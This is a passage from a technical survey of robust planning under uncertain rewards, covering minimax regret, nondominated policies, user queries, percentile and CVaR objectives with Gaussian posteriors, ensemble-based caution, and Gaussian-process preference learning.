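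Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid sampling altogether. They consider every reward function that has correlation ρ with the proxy on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. All of these functions have the same mean M and standard deviation V under that policy, so the reference policy serves as the baseline. Let z be a policy's average proxy reward, after rescaling the proxy to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let χ² measure how far the policy's occupancy vector has moved from the reference. Its worst-case return is

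M + V [ρz − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − z²)]

The first term in the brackets is the part of the true reward that the proxy predicts. The second is the loss if the unpredicted part is as low as possible wherever the policy spends more time than the reference. With ρ = 0.6 and z = 1, a policy with χ² = 1.25 beats the reference by at least 0.2V. With χ² = 2, a policy with the same proxy score could do worse than the reference by up to 0.2V.

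In five test environments, policies trained on this objective had better worst-case returns than policies from an earlier method, which optimises one fixed proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The bound applies only to policies that stay within the states the reference policy visits. In other states, the correlation does not limit the reward, so the worst case is unbounded.

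## Minimax regret in reward-uncertain Markov decision processes

A policy's regret under a given reward function is the difference between the best return available under that function and the policy's own return. The minimax regret policy minimizes its largest regret across the possible reward functions.

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, apply minimax regret to an MDP in which the designer knows the transitions but knows only that the reward vector r lies in a set ℛ. Linear constraints usually define this set. For example, an expert may bound the plausible rewards, or a user may agree that a reward is at least 3, which gives the constraint r(s, a) ≥ 3. The constraints make ℛ a polytope, which Regan and Boutilier assume is bounded.

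As before, let d be the occupancy vector of the agent's policy, and let d′ be that of a rival policy. The regret of d under a reward function r is

Regret(d, r) = max over d′ of (d′·r − d·r)

The maximum regret of d is the largest value of Regret(d, r) over all r in ℛ. The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves:

min over d of max over r in ℛ of max over d′ of (d′·r − d·r)

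The formula describes a game in which the agent commits to a policy, and an adversary then picks a reward function from ℛ and a second policy whose value exceeds that of the agent's policy by as much as possible. If the minimax regret is 2, the agent can choose a policy whose value is at most 2 below the best possible, whichever reward function in ℛ is the true one.

Regret is the difference between two returns, so an additive constant that could change the worst-case rule's choice cancels out. In the earlier example, actions 1 and 2 had rewards of 3 and 0 in one sample and 4 and 5 in the other. Their maximum regrets are 1 and 3, and subtracting 5 from both rewards in the second sample doesn't change them. Multiplying one candidate reward function by ten still multiplies every regret under it by ten, so all the candidates need a common scale.

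### Where regret and the worst case disagree

Suppose there are two candidate reward functions and two policies. Policy A returns 1 under both reward functions, and policy B returns 0 under one and 100 under the other.

| Policy | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 | Worst-case return | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| B with probability 0.99, otherwise A | 0.01 | 99.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

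The worst-case rule picks A, giving up a possible gain of 99 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Minimising the maximum regret favours B, whose maximum regret is 1, compared with 99 for A. If the agent follows B with probability p and A otherwise, its regret is p under reward 1 and 99(1 − p) under reward 2. These are equal at p = 0.99, which gives a minimax regret of 0.99. Randomising lowers the maximum regret only from 1 to 0.99 because the two possible losses are so unequal. If each policy could fall short of the other by 99, an even mixture would halve the maximum regret.

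Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because they consider worst-case policies too conservative. However, a missed gain of 99 and a loss of 99 produce the same regret. If randomised policies are not allowed, minimax regret would still select B even if B returned −97 under reward 1, because B's maximum regret would be 98 and A's would be 99. A designer may well want the conservative policy when some outcomes are catastrophic.

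### Constraint generation

The minimax regret policy is easy to compute when there are only a few candidate reward functions. Ordinary planning gives the best return V(rᵢ) for each candidate rᵢ, and a linear programme then finds the occupancy vector d and the smallest δ such that V(rᵢ) − d·rᵢ ≤ δ for every i.

Regret, V(r) − d·r, reaches its maximum over a polytope of reward functions at a corner, so only the corners need checking. This is because V(r) is the largest of many linear functions of r and therefore convex, and subtracting the linear term d·r leaves it convex. But when each unknown reward has its own interval, the number of corners grows exponentially. Twelve unknown rewards give 4,096 corners, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that computing minimax regret is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. The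 worst-case rule avoids this difficulty because its adversary minimises d·r, which is linear in r.

Constraint generation builds up the list of corners only as it needs them:

1. Solve the linear programme using only the reward functions and rivals found so far. This gives a policy and a provisional δ.
2. Search ℛ for the reward function and rival that give this policy its largest regret.
3. If that regret exceeds δ, add the pair as a new constraint and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

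Suppose the procedure starts with reward 2 and rival B in the example. The linear programme's first solution is B with δ = 0. B has a regret of 1 under reward 1, so the procedure adds a constraint for reward 1 with rival A. The next solution is the 99-to-1 mixture with δ = 0.99, and no reward function gives it a larger regret. Naive adversarial training cycled because it discarded earlier opponents, and fictitious play avoids this by averaging them. Constraint generation keeps every earlier opponent as a separate constraint, so it cannot cycle, and it stops because the polytope has finitely many corners.

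### Nondominated policies

Step 2 is the slow part because it searches over reward functions and rivals together. Regan and Boutilier speed it up by listing the nondominated policies, those optimal for at least one reward function in ℛ. The adversary's best rival is always on this list, so step 2 needs only one small linear programme per listed policy, to find the reward function that gives that policy the largest advantage over the agent's. On random MDPs with five actions and three to seven states, this took roughly a tenth as long as the earlier mixed-integer programming method.

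Their algorithm for compiling the list, πWitness, starts with a policy that is optimal for an arbitrary reward function. For each policy on the list, it tests the effect of taking a different action once in one state and then continuing as before. It uses a linear programme to search for a reward function in ℛ under which this change beats every listed policy. If there is one, the algorithm adds the optimal policy for that reward function. The list is complete when no such change succeeds. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, constraints and nondominated policies.

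The length of the list depends mostly on how many numbers it takes to specify the reward. Regan and Boutilier measured this on random MDPs with 64 states:

| Reward dimension | Average number of nondominated policies | Average running time of πWitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

By contrast, when the reward depended on just two features of the state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of policies from 3.5 to 11.3.

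Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, compile the same list faster by searching ℛ region by region. Each nondominated policy is optimal in one convex region, and the regions together cover ℛ. A policy remains optimal as long as changing the action in any single state would not improve it, which gives at most one linear inequality per state-action pair. These inequalities define the region's borders. The algorithm steps just across each border, finds the optimal policy there, and repeats this from every new region.

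In the example, at a fraction t of the way along the line of reward functions from reward 1 to reward 2, A returns 1 and B returns 100t, so the border is at t = 0.01. An algorithm that starts at reward 1 finds A, steps across the border, and finds B.

The work per policy doesn't depend on how many policies the algorithm has already found, so the running time grows linearly with the number of nondominated policies. But an MDP with 64 states and five actions has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ deterministic policies, and in the worst case nearly all of them could be nondominated.

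A partial list of policies is often enough. Suppose that, for every reward function in ℛ, the best listed policy comes within ε of the best return. Regan and Boutilier prove that the computed minimax regret is then at most ε too low, and that the chosen policy's maximum regret is at most 2ε above the minimum. On random MDPs with 256 states and six reward dimensions, a list of 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2 per cent. Compiling the list took under two hours, but each later regret calculation took less than 0.4 seconds.

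Oh and Kim's approximate version collects the policies along random straight lines through ℛ. On MDPs with 64 states, four reward dimensions and an average of 10,697 nondominated policies, it came within 5 per cent of the minimax regret in 26 seconds, while πWitness took 243 seconds. It needed 730 policies, compared with 72 for πWitness, because it had no rule for choosing the most useful policies first. The extra policies slow every later regret calculation.

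### Asking the user

Minimax regret is also useful for deciding when to stop asking questions, because it is an upper bound on how much further information about the reward could improve the return. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) ask questions of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?". They multiply the width of each reward's interval of possible values by the expected number of times the current policy collects that reward, and ask about the reward with the largest product. For example, they would ask about a reward with an interval of width 2 and 10 expected visits, which scores 20, before one with an interval of width 10 and 0.5 expected visits, which scores 5. The threshold b is the midpoint of the interval, so either answer halves the interval.

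Each answer shrinks ℛ, and some policies that were optimal for a discarded reward function are no longer optimal for any that remain. The program drops these policies from its list and uses the space for new ones. To choose additions, it calculates the list's error at the corners of the regions, where the error is largest, and adds the policy that is optimal at the worst corner. Unlike πWitness, this method guarantees a bound on the error at every stage.

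Regan and Boutilier tested the method on a model of a system that guides a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. The task has 14 steps, and at each one the system can wait, give a more or less intrusive prompt, or call a caregiver. The model has 3,012 state-action pairs. Its unknown reward has 12 dimensions, covering the value of finishing and making progress and the penalties for delay and for each kind of prompt. They kept fewer than 5 per cent of the nondominated policies so that calculating the minimax regret took at most a second, and they allowed ten seconds between questions for updating the list.

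About 12 questions cut the upper bound on regret to 20 per cent of its initial value, and about 60 were enough to find the optimal policy. With a fixed list, it took almost 35 questions to reach 20 per cent, and progress stalled at about 18 per cent after roughly 40. Sixty questions, spread evenly over the reward parameters, would halve each parameter's interval five times, to 1/32 of its original width, so the program can identify the best policy while the rewards remain slightly uncertain.

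The experiment generated its reward bounds at random and assumed the ten-second pause, so the counts describe an ideal user who answers every question correctly. One wrong answer can permanently remove the true reward function from ℛ, after which the guarantee no longer holds. A Gaussian process model can allow for noise in the answers. People may also find it hard to judge whether a state is worth at least some exact number, and Regan and Boutilier suggest asking them to compare whole trajectories instead.

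### Preparing a small set of policies

Another way to reduce regret is to prepare several policies and choose among them once the true reward is known. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study this option for a finite list of candidate MDPs that may differ in rewards, transitions or both. One of their motivating cases is medicine, where each treatment protocol may need separate clinical validation, so a hospital cannot prepare one for every type of patient. With k policies π₁, …, πₖ, the objective is

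min over π₁, …, πₖ of max over M of min over i of [V*(M) − V(M, πᵢ)]

Here V*(M) is the best return in candidate M, and V(M, πᵢ) is the return of policy πᵢ in M. In the example with A and B, preparing both policies reduces the regret from 0.99 to zero because the choice between them comes after the reward is known.

Their algorithm, KAPS, searches over ways of dividing the candidates into k groups and, for each group, over deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. It discards any branch that provably cannot beat the best solution so far. Across six kinds of benchmark, going from one policy to two consistently gave the largest reduction in regret, and in two of them it eliminated regret. The benchmark closest to pure reward uncertainty is machine maintenance with unknown labour and material costs. There, KAPS found provably optimal pairs of policies within about 100 seconds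 on average over ten random seeds, for problems with up to 501 states or up to 100 candidate cost functions.

Choosing between two prepared policies only requires knowing which group contains the true reward function. One well-chosen yes-or-no question could therefore be enough, whereas Regan and Boutilier's method needed dozens to find a single optimal policy. However, Lutz and colleagues assume that the true model is known before the policy runs, and human ratings seldom provide that certainty.

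They also prove that their problem is NP-hard even when k = 1. This is consistent with the simple linear programme for a finite list of reward functions, because their proof uses candidates with different transitions and allows only deterministic policies, whereas the linear programme relies on shared transitions and randomised policies.

### Cutting a reward set from a Gaussian process

Under a Gaussian posterior, maximum regret is unbounded, as is the worst case, so the designer has to restrict the reward function to a bounded set. The obvious choice is to allow rewards within two standard deviations of the mean at each input, which gives a polytope with two constraints per input.

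These intervals ignore the covariances. In the running example, with a rating of 1 at x = 0, they let the adversary set the reward at x = 1 to −0.98 and the reward at x = 2 to 2.12, so an agent that visits x = 1 has a maximum regret of 3.10. But the two rewards tend to rise and fall together, and x = 2 is better by only 1.03 when their difference is two standard deviations from its mean in favour of x = 2. If the agent can randomise between the two inputs, the minimax regret is 1.75 with the separate intervals alone and 0.68 if the difference must also lie within two standard deviations of its mean.

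Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, describe the same problem in planning over time. They represent uncertainty by a finite set of sampled MDPs and show that regret obeys a step-by-step recursion, which allows fast dynamic programming if the adversary may choose a different sample at every step. This makes the adversary too powerful, because it can combine the worst parts of samples that could never be true together. They therefore make the adversary keep one sample for n steps at a time. In tests on medical treatment, disaster rescue and an underwater glider, increasing n improved performance substantially but required much more computation.

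A designer can restore the covariances of a Gaussian process by keeping a weighted sum of rewards within a few standard deviations of its mean, which adds two linear constraints and leaves ℛ a polytope. Making ℛ an ellipsoid instead uses the whole covariance matrix. A third option is to draw complete reward functions from the posterior and solve the linear programme for that finite list, although the maximum regret, like the worst case, then tends to grow with the number of draws.

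The designer must also choose how wide to make the intervals. An interval extending two standard deviations either side of the mean contains the true reward about 95 per cent of the time, but the chance that all the true rewards lie within their intervals is 57 per cent for 12 independent rewards and below 1 per cent for 100. To cover all 100 with 95 per cent probability, each interval must extend about 3.5 standard deviations either side, which makes the agent guard against far more extreme combinations of rewards.

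Whatever its shape, the set does not include how probable each reward in it is. In the example with A and B, the minimax regret policy follows B 99 per cent of the time whether the probability of reward 2 is one half or one in a million, although B has the higher average return only if that probability exceeds 1 per cent.

Minimising average regret instead of maximum regret would use the probabilities, but it gives the Bayes-optimal policy again. The average regret is E[V(r)] − d·E[r]. The first term does not depend on the agent's policy, so minimising average regret means maximising d·E[r], the return under the mean reward.

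### Dependence on the rivals and rewards admitted

Critics of minimax regret object that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose the agent in the example gains a third policy, C, which returns 100 under reward 1 and −10,000 under reward 2. The best return under reward 1 rises from 1 to 100, so the maximum regret of B rises from 1 to 100, while that of A stays at 99. Even when randomising is allowed, the minimax regret policy switches from following B 99 per cent of the time to following A all the time, although it never follows C. Under the worst-case and average-case rules, adding a policy never reverses the ranking of A and B.

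One reply is that the rivals in a reward-uncertain MDP are all the policies available to the agent, not a hand-picked set, so C represents a return that the agent could have earned. This is fair, but it means that giving an agent a new tool can change its behaviour even if it never uses the tool.

Minimax regret also depends on which reward functions ℛ contains, though it is less sensitive to some additions than the worst-case rule is. If ℛ gains a reward function under which every policy returns −1,000, the worst-case rule can no longer distinguish A from B. The addition does not change any policy's maximum regret because, as Regan and Boutilier point out, a policy incurs regret under a reward function only if another policy does better under that function. An extreme reward function that heavily favours one policy can still determine the result.

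Asking the user questions is a more practical response. Once the answers have reduced the maximum regret to some small τ, the agent's policy is within τ of the best policy under every remaining reward function, so the choice of decision rule can make little difference. While the maximum regret is large, the recommended policy may depend heavily on where the designer drew the boundary of ℛ, and a Gaussian process does not determine that boundary.

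## Percentile guarantees under a Gaussian reward distribution

A designer with no good reason to choose a particular boundary for ℛ can choose a probability instead. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, rank policies by the expected return that each one reaches with a chosen probability. For example, a policy scores 5 at the 90 per cent level if its expected return is at least 5 with probability 0.9 under the reward distribution, and no higher threshold has that probability. Unlike minimax regret, this percentile objective accounts for how likely each reward function is. When the distribution is Gaussian, as a GP posterior is on a finite set of inputs, a standard solver can find the best policy.

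### From a probability to a penalty

Let ε be the probability of falling short that the designer will accept. The problem is to find the occupancy vector d that allows the largest y satisfying

P(d·r ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε

The return d·r is Gaussian with mean d·μ and standard deviation √(dᵀΣd), so the probability on the left is Φ((d·μ − y)/√(dᵀΣd)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Let z be the number for which Φ(z) = 1 − ε. The condition holds as long as d·μ − y is at least z√(dᵀΣd), so the largest possible y is

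y = d·μ − z √(dᵀΣd)

The designer's ε therefore sets the size of the penalty for uncertainty. The value of z is 1.28 for ε = 0.1 and 2.33 for ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.5, z is zero and the objective is the average return, because the median of a Gaussian equals its mean.

The occupancy vectors that some policy can produce satisfy linear constraints. No entry is negative, and the visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow from the states that lead to it. The term √(dᵀΣd) is the length of the vector Σ^(1/2)d. A problem that combines linear constraints with limits on the lengths of such vectors is a second-order cone program. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) note in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* that commercial solvers handle these programs efficiently. Dividing each d(s, a) in the solution by the total for state s gives the probability of taking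 action a there.

The method requires ε to be at most one half. Then z is nonnegative and the objective is concave, so any local maximum is global. If ε is larger, z is negative and the formula adds a bonus for uncertainty. The objective is then convex, and the solver can get stuck at one of many local maxima.

### Two options

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between option A, whose reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and option B, whose reward has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors in the two rewards are independent. If the agent chooses B with probability p, its expected reward has mean 1 + 0.5p and standard deviation √(0.01(1 − p)² + p²).

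| ε | Score of A alone | Score of B alone | Best share of B | Score at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.767 | −0.826 | 3% | 0.779 |
| 0.1 | 0.872 | 0.218 | 5% | 0.887 |
| 0.3 | 0.948 | 0.976 | 31% | 0.988 |
| 0.4 | 0.975 | 1.247 | 100% | 1.247 |

At ε = 0.1, A is far better than B, but a mixture with 5 per cent B is better still. Adding that much B raises the mean by 0.025 and the standard deviation by only 0.007, because the independent errors partly cancel. At ε = 0.4, the agent should always choose B. The best share of B jumps from 31 per cent to 100 per cent when ε rises from 0.30 to 0.31. Few designers could explain why they chose 0.30 rather than 0.31, so solving the problem for several values of ε is worthwhile.

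The guarantee applies to the expected return, the average over many runs with the same unknown reward function, so mixing helps a system that makes the same choice thousands of times. It doesn't help a system that chooses only once, because that system gets either A or B. In a single choice, the 5 per cent mixture has a 0.9 probability of yielding at least 0.867, slightly below the 0.872 for always choosing A.

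### Why the Gaussian assumption matters

Delage showed that the percentile problem is NP-hard for general reward distributions, even over a short fixed horizon (reported in Chen and Bowling, 2012, *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*). For example, if 100 sampled reward functions represent the distribution and ε = 0.1, the planner may ignore any ten of them. For each choice of ten, a linear programme finds the policy with the highest minimum return on the other 90, but there are about 17 trillion possible choices.

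Mixing two policies can also produce a lower score than either has alone. Suppose ten reward functions are equally likely. Policy P returns −10 under the first and 1 under the other nine, while policy Q returns −10 under the second and 1 under the rest. Each returns 1 with probability 0.9, so each scores 1 at ε = 0.1. An even mixture returns −4.5 under two of the ten functions, so it scores −4.5. Because a bad policy can lie between two good ones, a solver that improves a policy in small steps may never get from one good policy to the other.

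When the reward distribution is Gaussian, every policy's return is also Gaussian. The return at a given percentile is therefore always the same number of standard deviations below the mean, so the planner never has to choose which reward functions to ignore.

It also matters that the variance comes from uncertainty about the reward function and not from chance events during a run. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) proved that it is NP-hard to maximise the mean reward under a limit on the variance of the total reward an agent collects. That variance depends on which visits tend to occur in the same run, which the occupancy vector d does not record, whereas the variance of the expected return is simply dᵀΣd.

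### The same policy as a worst case

The percentile policy is also the worst-case policy for a particular set of reward functions. Write a reward vector as r = μ + Σ^(1/2)u, and let u be any vector of length at most z. These reward vectors fill an ellipsoid centred on μ, which is longest in the directions where the posterior is most uncertain. The return is d·μ + (Σ^(1/2)d)·u. It is lowest when u has length z and points directly away from Σ^(1/2)d, and its value there is

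d·μ − z √(dᵀΣd)

This is the percentile score. The reward vector that produces it is

r* = μ − z Σd / √(dᵀΣd)

The i-th entry of Σd is the covariance between the reward at input i and the policy's return. The least favourable reward function, r*, therefore lowers each reward in proportion to this covariance. In the example with A and B, when the agent uses the best mixture for ε = 0.1, r* gives both options a reward of 0.887, so the agent cannot gain by shifting towards either.

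An ellipsoid of this size can have a low probability of containing the true reward function. With two independent rewards and z = 1.28, the probability is 0.56, and with 100 rewards it is practically zero. The guarantee for the chosen policy still holds with probability 0.9, because most reward functions outside the ellipsoid give that policy a return above y. With 100 rewards, an ellipsoid would need a radius of 10.9 standard deviations to contain the true reward function with probability 0.9. Its lower bounds would then hold for every policy at once, but an agent that follows one policy needs only the bound for that policy.

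The radius grows without limit as ε approaches zero, but slowly. z is 4.75 when ε is one in a million and 6.0 when it is one in a billion. The score of any policy with an uncertain return therefore falls towards minus infinity, and Chen and Bowling dismiss worst-case analysis of unbounded distributions like this one as meaningless. The recommended policy still converges, because only the standard deviation matters when z is very large. In the example, the share of B approaches 1 per cent, which minimises the standard deviation.

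*Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) analyses a family of reward sets that includes the ellipsoid. Each set contains every reward vector within a distance α of a central one, and the paper shows that the worst-case return is the return under the central vector minus α times a norm of the occupancy vector d. The norm depends on how distance is measured. With Euclidean distance, the penalty is α√(d·d), which is smallest for policies that spread their visits evenly. If instead each reward can separately be wrong by up to α, the penalty is α times the total number of visits. That total is the same for every policy in a discounted process that never ends, so the policy with the best worst-case return is the best policy for the central reward function.

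### Why the penalty does not split into steps

Ordinary planning relies on dynamic programming, which works backwards from later states to earlier ones. A state's value is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, regardless of how the agent got there. This is possible because a return is a sum over steps. But the penalty z√(dᵀΣd) is a single square root over the whole run, so the amount one more visit adds to it depends on all the other visits.

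In the running example, with its single rating at x = 0, suppose the environment sends the agent to x = 1 and then lets it choose between x = 1 and x = −1. The two inputs have the same mean and standard deviation, so a recursion that values the second step on its own assigns them the same value. Visiting x = 1 twice repeats the same error, and the return reached with probability 0.9 is −0.82. Choosing x = −1 raises that return to 0.07, because the errors on the two sides of the rated point tend to cancel. If the environment had sent the agent to x = −1 first, x = 1 would be the better second choice.

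A simpler method is to subtract z standard deviations from the reward at every step and then plan as usual. This adds up the standard deviations as if all the errors moved together, so it never overstates a policy's score but can be far too cautious. It gives the mixture with 5 per cent B a score of 0.839 instead of 0.887, and so selects A alone.

Gadot and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Dynamic programming can take the worst case at every step, but if the set of reward functions links the rewards of different states, the recursion returns the answer for a larger set, the smallest one that contains the original and lets each state's rewards vary independently of the others. This larger set includes combinations of bad rewards that the original excluded.

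Gadot and colleagues instead calculate the least favourable reward function r* for the current policy, improve the policy slightly against it, and repeat. For a Gaussian posterior, each round requires one matrix-vector product, Σd. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can make the improvement, because r* is an ordinary reward function. The steps have to be small because an agent that retrained fully each round could alternate between policies. Against an agent that always chooses A, the least favourable rewards are 0.872 for A and 1.5 for B. The agent would switch to B, whose least favourable reward would then be 0.218, and so switch back. Gadot and colleagues prove that their gradual method converges.

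### Doubt about the distribution itself

A percentile guarantee depends on the assumed reward distribution, so if the kernel is wrong or the ratings are unrepresentative, the true probability of falling short may be well above ε. Ruan and colleagues address this by requiring the guarantee to hold for every reward distribution near a reference distribution, such as the GP posterior. They measure nearness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They express this distance in standard deviations under Σ.

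Consider a threshold η standard deviations below the mean return. An adversary who wants to raise the probability of falling short to ε will find it cheapest to take returns just above the threshold and push them down to it. If φ is the standard Gaussian density, the cost is

∫ (η − t) φ(t) dt, for t from z to η

The guarantee still holds if this cost is at least the radius θ within which the distribution may vary. Ruan and colleagues prove that the planner can therefore solve the original cone program with η in place of z. Uncertainty about the distribution thus has the same effect as a smaller ε.

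For ε = 0.1, a radius of 0.01 standard deviations raises the multiplier from 1.28 to 1.65, which corresponds to ε = 0.05. A radius of 0.1 standard deviations raises it to 2.75, which corresponds to ε = 0.003. Conversely, a small error in the posterior is enough to double the chance of missing the target.

Because of this equivalence, every radius corresponds to some smaller ε, so the extension never recommends a policy that the Gaussian objective could not. Ruan and colleagues tune only ε in their experiments. Measuring distances with Σ is also a weakness when the model underestimates the variance at some input. Changes to the reward there count as large distances, so the adversary can barely alter a prediction that is less reliable than its variance suggests.

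Ruan and colleagues also maximise a weighted average of the mean return and the percentile return, each under its least favourable distribution. When they estimated rewards from limited samples, this combination outperformed either component alone and two earlier robust methods, both on the mean return and on the returns at ε = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15.

### Conditional value at risk

A percentile does not depend on how bad the returns below it are. Policy P scores 1 at ε = 0.1 whether it returns −10 or −1,000 under the first reward function. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does depend on these returns, because it is the average of the worst fraction ε of returns. At ε = 0.1, P and Q each have a CVaR of −10, and their even mixture has a CVaR of −4.5. The mixture therefore ranks first under CVaR, although it ranked last under the percentile objective.

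Under a Gaussian distribution, this disagreement concerns only the size of the penalty. The CVaR of a policy is d·μ − c√(dᵀΣd), with c = φ(z)/ε. At ε = 0.1, c is 1.755, which is the value of z at ε = 0.04. An agent that maximises CVaR at the 10 per cent level will therefore choose the same policy as one that maximises the return it reaches with probability 0.96.

For other distributions, CVaR is easier to optimise than a percentile but can be harder to estimate. Ruan and colleagues simulated a choice between two options with heavy-tailed rewards, where one option was better by a fixed amount. With 1,000 samples of each option, comparing percentiles identified the better one more often than comparing CVaRs did, and the gap widened as the tails grew heavier. A few extreme samples can dominate the average of a tail but barely move a percentile.

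Chen and Bowling explain why CVaR is easier to optimise than the percentile objective by describing each as a way of weighting the percentiles of a policy's return. The average-case rule weights all percentiles equally, and the worst-case rule puts all the weight on the lowest. The percentile objective puts all the weight on one chosen percentile, and CVaR spreads it evenly over those below a cut-off. Chen and Bowling prove that a planner can efficiently find an approximately optimal policy if the weight never increases from lower to higher percentiles and changes smoothly enough. The percentile objective violates this condition because it gives no weight to percentiles below its target.

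They then introduce a rule that satisfies the condition and needs only samples from the reward distribution. For a given policy, it draws N reward functions, finds the k under which the policy does worst, and averages its returns over those k. Setting k = N gives the average case, and a small k with a large N approaches the worst case. If N grows while k/N stays fixed, the result approaches CVaR at the level k/N. The ratio therefore sets the degree of caution, whereas an agent that uses only the single worst sample becomes more pessimistic as it draws more samples.

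When k and N are small, their individual values still matter, not just their ratio. With a Gaussian posterior, the 1-of-5 rule subtracts an average of 1.16 standard deviations from the mean return and the 10-of-50 rule subtracts about 1.37, compared with 1.40 for CVaR at the 20 per cent level. Chen and Bowling compared the two rules in a model of a diabetic patient who chooses an insulin dose at each of three daily meals, with uncertain rewards and transitions. Across more than 10,000 sampled models, the 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy in the worst fifth of cases and worse in the good ones.

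To find a policy, Chen and Bowling treat the rule as a game in which an adversary picks the k worst of N randomly drawn models, which the agent doesn't see. In each round, the algorithm draws new models, finds the k worst for the current policy, and updates the policy against them, so it never has to store the adversary's plan for every possible draw. With uncertain rewards and known transitions, the computing time is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and time steps. Sampling is unnecessary for a Gaussian posterior, because the k-of-N score is again the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations and the cone program applies. It is useful when the distribution has no convenient formula, as with a collection of neural networks.

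### Training against the worst of an ensemble

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, used the k-of-N rule to test whether an agent would act cautiously in unfamiliar situations without being told which actions are safe. They represented the reward distribution with an ensemble of neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points and in different orders. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

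1. Draw N networks from the ensemble and use each one to predict the reward of every action.
2. Find the k networks under which the current policy does worst, and average their predictions.
3. Calculate how much better each action would have done than the current policy under that average, and add any advantage to a running total for the action.
4. Set the new probability of each action in proportion to its total, and repeat.

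One task used 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The agent earned 1 for naming the digit correctly and 0 for naming it wrongly, and an eleventh action, asking for help, always earned 0.25. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothing and letters, for which the ten digit labels make little sense. An agent that maximised one network's predictions asked for help on fewer than 2 per cent of the clothing images, because it passed over the certain 0.25 whenever the network predicted a higher reward for any of the ten labels.

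The 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 29 per cent of the clothing images when a single policy had to cover all of them and the algorithm evaluated the networks by their average over the whole set. The figure rose to 89 per cent when the algorithm treated each image as a separate problem and found the worst network for that image. The corresponding rate for letters was 68 per cent, and the letters on which the agent still guessed were mostly those, such as o, s and z, that resemble digits. On ordinary digits, even the most cautious agents asked for help less than 2 per cent of the time, and all the agents were at least 96.9 per cent accurate.

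The gap between 29 and 89 per cent comes from the same property of the penalty that rules out dynamic programming. A network may undervalue the guess for one boot and overvalue it for the next, so the errors partly cancel in the average over all images. An agent optimizing its average reward therefore has less reason to be cautious than one facing a single strange image. Someone relying on the system for a single decision would probably prefer the more cautious version.

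In another task, which had no help action, agents labelled images of digits. Choosing label a earned a + 1 if it was correct and lost (a + 2)/9 if it was wrong, so higher labels offered larger gains and larger losses. On unfamiliar images, the agents with a low k/N chose lower labels on average. The researchers then added a help action that earned 0.05 when an extra input signalled that help was available and lost 11/9 otherwise. The cautious agents often asked for help when it was available. When it was unavailable, they never asked and chose low labels instead.

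The agent avoids uncertainty only if it has a more certain option and enough data to recognise it. When the researchers repeated the original task with random noise in the rewards and only 1 per cent of the digit images, lowering k/N no longer made the agent ask for help. The networks had not yet learned that asking always gave about the same reward, so their predictions differed for asking as well as for the labels. With 10 per cent of the images, the link between k/N and caution was stronger than with the full set.

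The last task required planning. A car on a two-lane road earned 1 for each space it moved forward, lost 2 for each space off the road, and lost twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only on the roadside in training, but also on the road in the test. Agents that ignored uncertainty almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds. Only some networks in the ensemble predicted the collision penalty for obstacles on the road, and an agent trained against the few that predicted the lowest rewards took that penalty into account.

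Mohammedalamen and colleagues proved that the method also converges for tasks without a fixed end, such as the driving task. Their implementation stores the policy as a table, evaluates it exactly under every sampled network, and assumes known transitions, all of which become difficult in larger problems. The 1-of-20 agents also used an ensemble of 2,000 networks, 20 for each of 100 rounds. An ensemble of that size is practical for digit images but not for reward models with billions of parameters.

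## Gaussian process rewards learned from human answers

The percentile objective takes the reward distribution as fixed. A designer who can still ask people questions can also use the variance to choose the questions whose answers would be most informative. Researchers who fitted Gaussian processes to human feedback have mainly used the variance this way.

### How a comparison enters a Gaussian process

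A Gaussian process can take in numerical ratings exactly, but people more often give comparisons. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, proposed a likelihood for them that later systems adopted. They assume that a person perceives the reward of each option with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² and picks the option that seems better. The probability of choosing a over b is then

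P(a preferred to b) = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / (√2 σ))

This is the probit likelihood. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the logistic function instead of Φ, and the two curves have almost the same shape.

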